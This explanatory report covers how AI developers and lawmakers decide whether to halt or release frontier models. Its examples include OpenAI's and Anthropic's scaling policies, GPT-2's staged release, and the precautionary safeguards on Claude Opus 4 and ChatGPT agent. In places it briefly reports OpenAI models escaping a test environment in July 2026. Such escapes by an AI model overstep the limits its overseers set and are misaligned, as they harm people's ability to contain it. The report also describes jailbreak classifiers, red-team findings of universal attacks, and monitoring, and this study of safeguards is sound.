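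The instruction applies to models that have reached Critical, so a company that took longer to make the formal finding could continue development for longer, subject only to the less precise rule about forecasts. This gives OpenAI a reason to stay at "cannot rule out", although an early announcement also draws public attention to the model.

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI released Astra soon after rating it Critical, so whether the company kept to the halt clause depends on whether the safeguards it had announced by then meet a Critical standard.

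### When a rival releases a comparable model

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and then determine that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

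The reasoning behind the clause is that safeguards on one model achieve less when criminals can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival's unrestricted model could already find zero-days in hardened systems, OpenAI's refusals would inconvenience defenders without keeping the ability from attackers. But a second source of the same help can still add to the danger, for example if it is cheaper or easier to use.

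The requirement to stay stricter than the rival also gives little protection if standards fall step by step. Suppose one company drops a check on its customers, and OpenAI loosens its own checks in response but stays slightly stricter. A third company can then point to OpenAI and do the same. Each might truthfully say it was more careful than the one before. The public announcement at least lets outsiders object to the first step.

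OpenAI can also take rivals into account without announcing anything. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other evidence, the risk from comparable models that other companies have already released. The group might therefore accept weaker safeguards than it would have if OpenAI had been first, without calling this an adjustment to the requirements.

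### What became of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic once made a firmer promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards required at each, and included a commitment to pause.

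Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced this promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will work toward the recommendations but does not commit to following them alone. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

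The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay development and release in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

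Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, when commercial pressure to release would be strongest. The commitments also have little to do with cyberattacks. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" when it can replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or when AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress, so a model could be extremely good at cyberattacks without meeting that definition.

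The policy has no separate cyber threshold either. Its four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. So when Anthropic limits access to a model because of its hacking ability, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview, it has to rely on its own judgement.

Anthropic is free to do more than it has promised. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could pause development whenever it saw fit, and the July version of its policy adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment applies. This lets Anthropic respond to dangers the policy does not mention, but outsiders cannot hold the company to a pause it has only said it would consider.

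In a forum post, the person who led the drafting of version 3.0 defended the change as the right way to reduce risk, but conceded that readers could easily have taken the old policy as a promise to pause unilaterally and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. On the forum LessWrong, a critic of Anthropic argued that the old text had read as unconditional and called the move to a conditional policy "massive".

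The critic is right that the change is large, because a promise that depends on what competitors do is much weaker than one that does not, even if Anthropic always had doubts about pausing alone. It is harder to judge whether the change makes the world less safe, because that depends on whether rivals would have slowed down if Anthropic had.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind handle uncertainty

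Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in which it assesses the remaining danger from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final say on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models.

They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Anthropic has a stronger internal check on this point than OpenAI, whose clause on rival releases requires a public announcement but no special board vote.

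In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, which put the burden on the company to show that a dangerous capability was absent. This became harder as models improved, and by the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found it "increasingly difficult" to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its threshold for automated research.

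Under the newer policy, a Risk Report must discuss the remaining danger whether or not Anthropic thinks a model has crossed a threshold, so the company can explain its reasoning without first reaching a definite yes or no. But the report may describe serious uncertainty and still end with a decision to release, whereas under the old policy a model that crossed a threshold could not go ahead without specified safeguards.

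Google DeepMind has an intermediate step that OpenAI and Anthropic lack. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Below each level, the company sets an "alert threshold" on its early-warning tests. A model that crosses it may reach the critical level before the next round of tests, so Google DeepMind prepares a response. Google's internal governance bodies oversee the process. If a model has reached a critical level, they must find its safety case adequate before general release.

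In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. Google thought a revised model might reach that level within months and sped up its work on safeguards. An alert threshold makes it easier to act early because the company does not have to argue about whether the model is already dangerous. When a model scores far above the threshold but its real ability is in doubt, Google's governance bodies still have to judge the case, much as OpenAI's leadership does.

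### What the law can stop

Most of the rules that apply to a release leave the decision with the developer:

| Law or agreement | Main duty | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No, but the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents | No, but the state can seek fines |
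| EU AI Act, with powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Assess and reduce the systemic risks of the most capable models | Yes, the European Commission can demand restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Adopt internal controls and use outside auditors | No, it is voluntary |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the website TensorFeed, its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Before releasing a new model, such a developer must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk. The state does not approve the assessment, but the developer must follow its published framework and can be fined for breaking a promise made there.

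A company can therefore influence its legal duties by choosing what to put in that document. For California, OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, rather than its *Preparedness Framework*. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk sufficiently. The highest of its three cyber tiers repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s definition of Critical almost word for word but omits the instruction to halt development.

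To enforce the halt under SB 53, California would probably have to argue that the *Preparedness Framework* is also part of OpenAI's legal framework. This argument has some basis, because OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices. The company can also change the newer document if it publishes and justifies material changes within 30 days. Critics have already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

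The legal document covers smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework*. It includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, while the framework covers only harm that reaches thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that shut down several hospitals could fall under the first definition but not the second.

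New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators later agreed on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, which could alert officials to a dangerous model but not prevent its release.

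The European Commission has the strongest power. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can request information, evaluate a model itself, and demand that the provider reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

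A company does not need the Commission's permission before release, so the Commission's power is most useful against a model already on the European market. Withdrawal may come too late for a model capable of cyberattacks, because it does not remove the exploits that users have already obtained. The Commission also cannot stop a company from offering the model elsewhere.

The latest agreement in the United States relies on the companies' cooperation and gives nobody legal authority to block a model. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the accord, which covers internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). An auditor could make it harder for a company to ignore its own policy.

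### Disputes over vague standards and the final say

The most common criticism is that the companies have promised too little for anyone to hold them to. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the 2025 version for its clearer structure and for covering misaligned models used inside the company. But it argues that the text "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally does not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

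OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), by contrast, presents the same version as setting stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The framework partly supports this, because it requires OpenAI's staff to choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. But the staff set that level themselves for each release, and the framework gives no minimum. If monitors caught 95% of simulated attackers, one reviewer could call the remaining risk acceptable and another could call it reckless without either breaking a rule.

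Anthropic defends flexibility more openly. It found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to require a strong argument for safety. It admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, so it wants outside bodies to eventually decide which arguments are adequate. Until such bodies have real authority, flexibility mostly benefits the company judging its own model.

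The companies can also rewrite their policies. The first version of OpenAI's framework included a Critical threshold for persuasion, which the 2025 version dropped. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other policies and society-wide measures would deal with it better. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". A company may have good reasons to remove a threshold, but its ability to do so makes it less certain that a threshold will still apply when a model reaches it.

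Another dispute concerns the chief executive's power to overrule the advisers. OpenAI's policy provides for board oversight, written records of the advisers' reasoning, and a right for employees to request a summary of the results and raise concerns. These measures make it harder to overrule the advisers quietly, but they do not give them a veto, and the people they advise decide whether to reappoint them.

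The board's oversight is therefore the main check, and critics doubt that it works. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit mission, writes that the Safety and Security Committee "supposedly" has an effective right to approve the company's actions, including the power to halt a release. It regards the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 as the most significant test of this arrangement so far. The incident shows that a power to stop releases does little to prevent harm during testing, though it doesn't show that the committee ignored a warning.

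OpenAI has since added checks before release, though it does not appear to have published a new *Preparedness Framework*. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it reaches the public. The company also prepares safety cases and believes that frontier models should train without live internet access. The internal advisers and the board committee keep their roles, but OpenAI writes only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. In October, OpenAI had asked governments to enact safety requirements and strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. Such testing would give officials their own evidence, but to act on it they would also need the legal power to delay a release.

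## GPT-2 in 2019: a release in stages

On February 14, 2019, before any of these policies or laws existed, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 and declined to release the full version. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research group was previously known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons. Over the next nine months, OpenAI published four versions of increasing size, ending with the full one.

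GPT-2 generated text by repeatedly predicting the next word, so it could continue any passage a user gave it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the quality of the model's writing unprecedented, but reported that it produced reasonable text only about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and did worse on technical ones. The model sometimes changed the subject abruptly or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

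### A forecast of misuse

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce fake social media posts, spam and phishing messages. Only phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords or money, had much to do with cyberattacks. People could already do all of this by hand, but the model would make it cheaper.

The company withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training data. It published a technical paper, code for generating text, and a small version of the model. The small version had 124 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights), compared with 1.5 billion in the full version.

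OpenAI had no capability threshold and no formal test of whether GPT-2 was too dangerous to publish. It based the delay on samples of fluent text, a demonstration in which it trained the model further to write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating, and a forecast that people would misuse the model and that waiting would help. The Next Web reported that Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, publicly asked how anyone should assess the risk of things that "need to be tested empirically for capabilities", and who should do it.

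OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". When the full model came out, The Next Web's headline, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), repeated a claim that OpenAI's announcement had not made. The samples showed what GPT-2 could do, but nobody knew what people would do with it. The uncertainty about Astra in August 2026 was different, because OpenAI did not yet know how capable the model was.

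### Four versions in nine months

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a "staged release", in which it would publish a family of models gradually, with time after each step to study the effects.

| Date in 2019 | Version released | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million parameters | Published a paper and code for generating text |
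| May | 355 million | Shared the two larger versions with partners and published samples of GPT-2's writing for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | Published a legal agreement that other organizations could use to share models |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | Published a tool for detecting GPT-2's writing |

OpenAI's early posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.

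Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily each version produced coherent text, how much human work it still needed, how soon others would publish something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses. It concluded that the 355-million-parameter version was riskier than the small one but much safer than the full one, and that many groups could already train a similar model. OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave each factor, and admitted it was still unsure about some of them.

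By August, four research organizations were studying both the 774-million-parameter version and the unreleased full model. Cornell University examined how easily generated text deceives readers, the University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether generated text could still be detected after the model was trained further. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined what extremists could do with the model.

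OpenAI chose these partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, later proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, so that outside testers would not have to fear losing their access if they reported something unflattering.

### What the studies found

In August, OpenAI reported the Cornell researchers' finding that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected GPT-2's articles from among its outputs, as a propagandist would, so the result shows what a person and the model could do together.

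In November, OpenAI reported that readers gave the 355-million version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last increase was small, less than a third of the one before it, and this made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Comparing a new version with the one already published is a sensible way to estimate the harm that one more release would add. However, a developer that makes only this comparison can reach a dangerous level through a series of small steps.

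The detection results were less encouraging. In August, OpenAI wrote that a practical detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The detector it published in November caught about 95% of the full model's output. This difference matters when most posts are written by people. If 10,000 of a million posts were machine-written, a detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the human posts would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones. Only 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. If the detector caught 99.9% and wrongly flagged 0.1%, that share would be about 91%. OpenAI concluded that nobody should rely on its detector alone, and acknowledged that publishing it could also help people evade detection.

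The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on texts from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each. OpenAI had written in August that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan to release the full model. It never said how serious a finding would have to be to change the plan, and it released the full model after the Middlebury finding.

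OpenAI also watched for misuse. By November it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but found "no strong evidence of misuse". The company acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It also had no way to monitor people who downloaded the model and ran it themselves, so the lack of evidence was only mildly reassuring.

### Hype, closed science and two students at Brown

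Many machine-learning researchers disliked the decision, while people working on AI policy mostly reacted positively, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Some policy specialists welcomed an attempt to develop publication norms even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

Critics accused OpenAI of a media stunt. They had some grounds for suspicion, because OpenAI had picked the published samples by hand and outsiders could not check them against the full model. IEEE Spectrum reported that the researcher Zachary Lipton thought the most remarkable thing about the controversy was how "unremarkable" the technology was. Others complained that OpenAI was holding back an important advance. These two complaints are hard to reconcile, since withholding an unremarkable model would do little harm to science, though it would also give the public little protection. Outsiders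 cannot easily establish OpenAI's motives, but the company published the model's failings and its own doubts along with the impressive samples.

Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, raised a more concrete objection about research. She said that OpenAI was making the field "more closed and inaccessible" and putting academics at a disadvantage, according to a report on The Lowdown Blog (2019). Lawfare credited OpenAI with reducing this problem by sharing the model with trusted partners, though this did not help researchers OpenAI had not chosen.

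People also disagreed about how new the danger was. Some compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had long made it possible to fake images. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release but agreed that analyzing misuse properly requires people from several fields and knowledge of the history of those fields.

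Meanwhile, others were rebuilding the model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, described training a model of the same size with free computing power from Google, about 200 hours of work and €600–800 of his own money. He planned to publish it on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

OpenAI then helped him measure his copy, which was much worse than the original. On one standard test of predicting text, where lower scores are better, it scored 43.79 against GPT-2's 18.67. In *Addendum*, Leahy wrote that he doubted his model was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had published. He still kept it private, partly because someone might use it to build a stronger one more quickly. Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed its paper closely, so the details OpenAI left out may have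 made a difference.

OpenAI's staged release did not stop a group at Brown University from replicating GPT-2. Between OpenAI's August release and its final one, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version in *OpenGPT-2*. It performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. Two master's students with no experience in language modelling did the work by adapting public code from Grover, a similar text generator. They estimated that the training would cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. The group had asked OpenAI's researchers for missing details several times, without success. It argued that many others could do the same work, and that large language models were the best available tool for detecting text generated by such models.

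AVID (2023), a catalogue of weaknesses in AI systems, lists this case as evidence that a malicious group with enough skill and computing power could also have rebuilt GPT-2.

### Buying time and setting a norm

OpenAI had anticipated replication, writing in February that some researchers could reproduce its results. It expected the delay to limit how many organizations did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It also wanted to start a debate about when researchers should withhold their work, like the debates already under way in biotechnology and cybersecurity.

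By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it knew of no public release of a full-sized copy. The delay therefore lasted partly because other developers also held back. OpenAI reported that Hugging Face and the Grover team had explicitly adopted similar staged approaches, while the startup AI21 Labs had published only a smaller version of its own text generator. But a norm of restraint affects only developers who accept it, and malicious groups have no reason to announce that they have a copy.

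By November, other developers had released larger language models than GPT-2, so the delay could hardly have stopped anyone determined to get a model that capable. OpenAI finished its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

The absence of visible misuse could mean that OpenAI overestimated the danger or that the delay helped. The 774-million-parameter version was almost as convincing as the full model and had been public since August without any known abuse. This favours the first explanation, although a few months is a short time.

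### How far the comparison with cyberattacks goes

GPT-2 shows that a developer only partly controls how long a delay lasts. The delay ends when another capable group publishes a comparable model, so the developer needs to know what it wants to finish before then. A rival company might be able to rebuild a model trained with 10^26 computing operations, the level at which California's law applies, though two students with $50,000 could not.

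A developer that delays a model with strong cyber skills can also do more useful work during the delay than OpenAI could in 2019, because it can use the model to help defenders fix flaws. OpenAI's partners could study fake text and try to detect it, but no software update could keep readers from believing it.

The evidence also differs, because testers can check whether an exploit works but cannot measure the effects of disinformation as directly. The Cornell survey measured whether people found an article credible, which does not show that a campaign of such articles would change an election. A developer can therefore define a threshold for cyber capability more precisely than OpenAI could have defined one for GPT-2, although the definition of Critical leaves much to judgement.

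Keeping GPT-2 from the public also removed nearly all the danger, because it could only write text. It could not break out of a test environment the way later OpenAI models did in July 2026.

OpenAI was somewhat optimistic in believing that cybersecurity had a useful tradition to follow. Elastic's *Why we release our security research* was written by security researchers who had published tools that attackers could misuse. It said that their field lacked norms for the misuse of machine learning, and it recommended a thoughtful debate before each release.

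The largest difference from a model like Astra is that OpenAI published GPT-2's weights at every stage, so it could cancel later releases but not withdraw weights it had already published. A developer that keeps its weights private can still withdraw the model, but only while the weights stay secret. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

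## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent in 2025: safeguards applied as a precaution

By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had both defined in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards, which OpenAI had not done for GPT-2. Their tests still could not always establish whether a model had those abilities. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards against biological weapons, and in July OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent. Both companies made precautionary designations, meaning that they treated their models as above the threshold for these safeguards although no one had shown that the models had crossed it.

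### Anthropic's rule for a model near the threshold

Anthropic's policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All the company's earlier models had run under ASL-2, which included training to refuse dangerous requests and defences against opportunistic theft of the weights. ASL-3 required protections that could withstand persistent misuse and most attempts at theft. A model needed ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

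Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had to apply the higher level of protection if a model reached the threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below it. The same post describes the decision on Opus 4 as voluntary, because the policy let Anthropic use a higher standard than it was sure it needed. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic chose ASL-3 before it had finished testing, and the policy would have required ASL-3 anyway while the tests were unfinished.

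Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which covers Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, distinguishes two kinds of test. If a model does badly enough on a "rule-out" test, Anthropic can conclude that it is below a threshold. A "rule-in" test is harder and meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold, usually through a trial with human participants. Anthropic mostly ran rule-out tests. When Opus 4 did well on some of them, the company could no longer use those results to call the model safe, but it still had no proof that the model was dangerous.

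One internal team compiled the results in a report, using the best score any version of the model achieved during training, and a second team criticized the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then chose the safety level.

### The trial of help with acquiring biological weapons

Anthropic wanted to know whether the model would help people more than the internet already does, which a quiz cannot measure. It gave groups of 8–10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a list of key steps.

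Anthropic measured "uplift", the average score of a group with Claude divided by that of the group without it. It had judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk. The group without Claude averaged 25%. The group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, an uplift of 1.70, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

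Opus 4 was therefore below the pre-set cut-off, but Anthropic considered the result too close to it to rule out the need for ASL-3. This was sensible, because the ratio is unreliable with such small groups. If the group without Claude had averaged 20%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of 3.15. Anthropic estimated that group's average to within 13 percentage points either way, so a difference of five points would not be surprising.

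Other tests gave mixed results. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days questioning the models and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, though it made errors that would have stopped many attackers. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat human experts on 17, far below Anthropic's threshold of 27 and one fewer than the previous model. Anthropic trusted this result less because human graders marked the answers inconsistently.

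In two long virology exercises, Anthropic took a score below 50% as ruling the capability out and a score above 80% as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, also above the rule-out line on both. But Anthropic decided that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3, because it had given people less help in the trial and Deloitte had found it similar to its predecessor. Applied strictly, the cut-offs would have cleared Opus 4 in the human trial and left Sonnet 4 unresolved in virology. Anthropic treated the two models differently because it judged all the evidence together.

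### Excluding the next level up

Before releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to establish that the model did not need ASL-4. At that level, the company was concerned that a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, for example in designing new weapons. It was confident that Opus 4 was well below this threshold.

The conclusion was based largely on how little the model had improved on harder tasks. On unusual questions about engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 45% and its predecessor 41%, a difference within the margin of error. All the models scored clearly below the rule-out threshold in four of six computational biology exercises. An outside expert who questioned Opus 4 for two days thought it unlikely to help specialists to a seriously concerning degree.

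Anthropic had less evidence here than its confident wording suggests. It called its work on ASL-4 threats preliminary, it had no clear pass mark for the questions about engineering organisms, and models could solve some of the computational tasks using published literature. Still, all these results supported the same conclusion, and a model that could not reliably help a beginner avoid critical errors was probably some way from being able to transform a state programme.

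### Protections built before anyone knew they were necessary

Anthropic could release Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it had started preparing months earlier. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that, after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to give its next leading model the stronger safeguards even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready in time and expected the first version to need fixes.

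The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block dangerous material. Anthropic listed prohibited, borderline and clearly permitted uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly against universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's safeguards across many questions. Its experts thought a weapon-maker would need help with a long series of difficult steps, so they considered it less important to block every isolated fact. Anthropic also used slower monitoring afterward to find attacks the classifiers had missed, and it paid outside researchers to report new ones. It could exempt vetted organizations from some blocks so that legitimate research could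 continue.

A thief who copied the weights could run the model without these safeguards, so Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls. For example, employees needed a second person's approval to access the weights. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, a low limit would make theft slow enough to detect. The ASL-3 standard did not cover sophisticated state attackers or employees with privileged access.

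### OpenAI's reasoning about ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had also prepared in advance. In June 2025 its executives told Axios that they expected some successors of o3, the company's leading reasoning model, to reach High capability in biology (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). A model at that level can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. BGR quoted OpenAI's promise not to release such a model until the company was confident it had sufficiently reduced the risks.

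ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on July 17, could search the web, combine many sources, run code and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition of High. It treated the model as High because its earlier models had already been very close to that threshold, and this one was slightly better. OpenAI argued that recent gains, though each might look minor, could together take a model over the threshold. In 2019, by contrast, it had treated the small difference between the last two versions of GPT-2 as a reason to publish the larger one.

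The tests were consistent with a modest advance. On a set of questions about faulty laboratory procedures, ChatGPT agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median expert. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, chose ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. On 15 hard virology questions that o3 usually failed, ChatGPT agent failed too.

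Seven outside experts also tried a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes and would particularly help graduate students with laboratory experience. But its mistakes could have wasted months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

### How the safeguards performed

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended the High designation and later found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and any detailed, practical help with biology that could be used for both good and harm. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second model checked them for dangerous content. Staff could ban users and, in extreme cases, notify the police.

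On difficult prompts written by specialists, the trained model gave a safe response 87.9% of the time. The first classifier caught 96% of biology-related material, and the second model caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in a hard test. If these layers failed independently, about 2.4% of the specialists' prompts would still get a harmful answer through to the user. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the figures come from different tests and a clever jailbreak may defeat several layers at once. The safeguards also affected honest users, since about a third of the content the second model flagged in its test was harmless.

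OpenAI tested a pre-release version of ChatGPT agent on people with scientific backgrounds outside biology. They took two quizzes on creating a biological threat, using ordinary internet resources for one and the agent for the other. The average score on questions about the toxin abrin rose from 44.7% with internet resources to 50.5% with the agent, while the average for anthrax fell slightly, from 37.8% to 36.9%. OpenAI had designed the experiment to detect a large effect and found none, though the abrin result is consistent with a smaller one.

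Anthropic's trial cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's quiz, because Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure what the model could do, while OpenAI left them on to see whether they worked. The quiz therefore gives little reason to think that the model was harmless without safeguards.

More skilled attackers did better. The UK's AISI, which had access to OpenAI's written rules and the monitors' reasoning, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI fixed all seven, which made the release safer, but the findings also suggest that determined people could find more.

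### Why doubt did not stop either release

The two decisions were similar:

| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Uplift of 2.53 in the planning trial, against a cut-off of 2.8, and mixed results elsewhere | Small gains over models that were already close to High |
| Rule applied | ASL-3 unless the model is clearly far enough below the threshold | High safeguards as a precaution |
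| Who decided | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation |
| What the company held back | Help with biological weapons | The same, plus detailed help with biology that has both good and harmful uses |

Because of their uncertainty, both companies used extra computing power, did more security work and wrongly blocked some requests, but neither withheld its model. This approach is attractive when testing is slow. Anthropic observed that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, and a precautionary designation let the company release Opus 4 in the meantime. Anthropic could return the model to ASL-2 if later tests showed that it was below the threshold, and the protections would already be in place if they showed that it had crossed it.

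OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card soon applied the High designation to the reasoning version of that model in almost the same words, again without definitive evidence.

A developer can apply higher-level safeguards as a precaution only if they already exist. If Anthropic had obtained the same test results for Opus 4 before building its classifiers or strengthening its security, its rule would still have required ASL-3, and the company would have had to wait until it could meet that standard. Even with ASL-3 ready, it would have had to wait if it could not rule out the need for ASL-4 and had no ASL-4 safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 policy had no finished set of safeguards for Critical cyber capability and required the company to halt development until it had specified them.

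The safeguards must also suit the danger. OpenAI expected someone trying to make a weapon to need weeks or months of persistent questioning, which gives a company time to notice and ban the user. A cyberattacker may need only one working exploit, and can use it before anyone reviews the conversation. Filters on users' conversations do little against a model that goes beyond its assigned task inside the company.

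### Disputes over the evidence and the safeguards

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, criticized the evidence behind Anthropic's decision. They could not tell where the cut-offs for uplift came from, because Anthropic had published neither its reasoning nor the grading scheme. They also pointed out that five times the control group's 25% would be 125%, which is impossible if the maximum score is 100%. A plan-writing task also does not test whether someone can do the laboratory work or get access to the equipment.

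Anthropic had acknowledged some of this in its system card. It called written trials much weaker than real-world evidence, and said it was funding longer studies of laboratory skills and keeping some thresholds and results private because they were sensitive. It shared its full assessment with its outside testing partners. It is reasonable to withhold details that could help an attacker, but as Ho and Berg noted, the range of possible scores would hardly help one.

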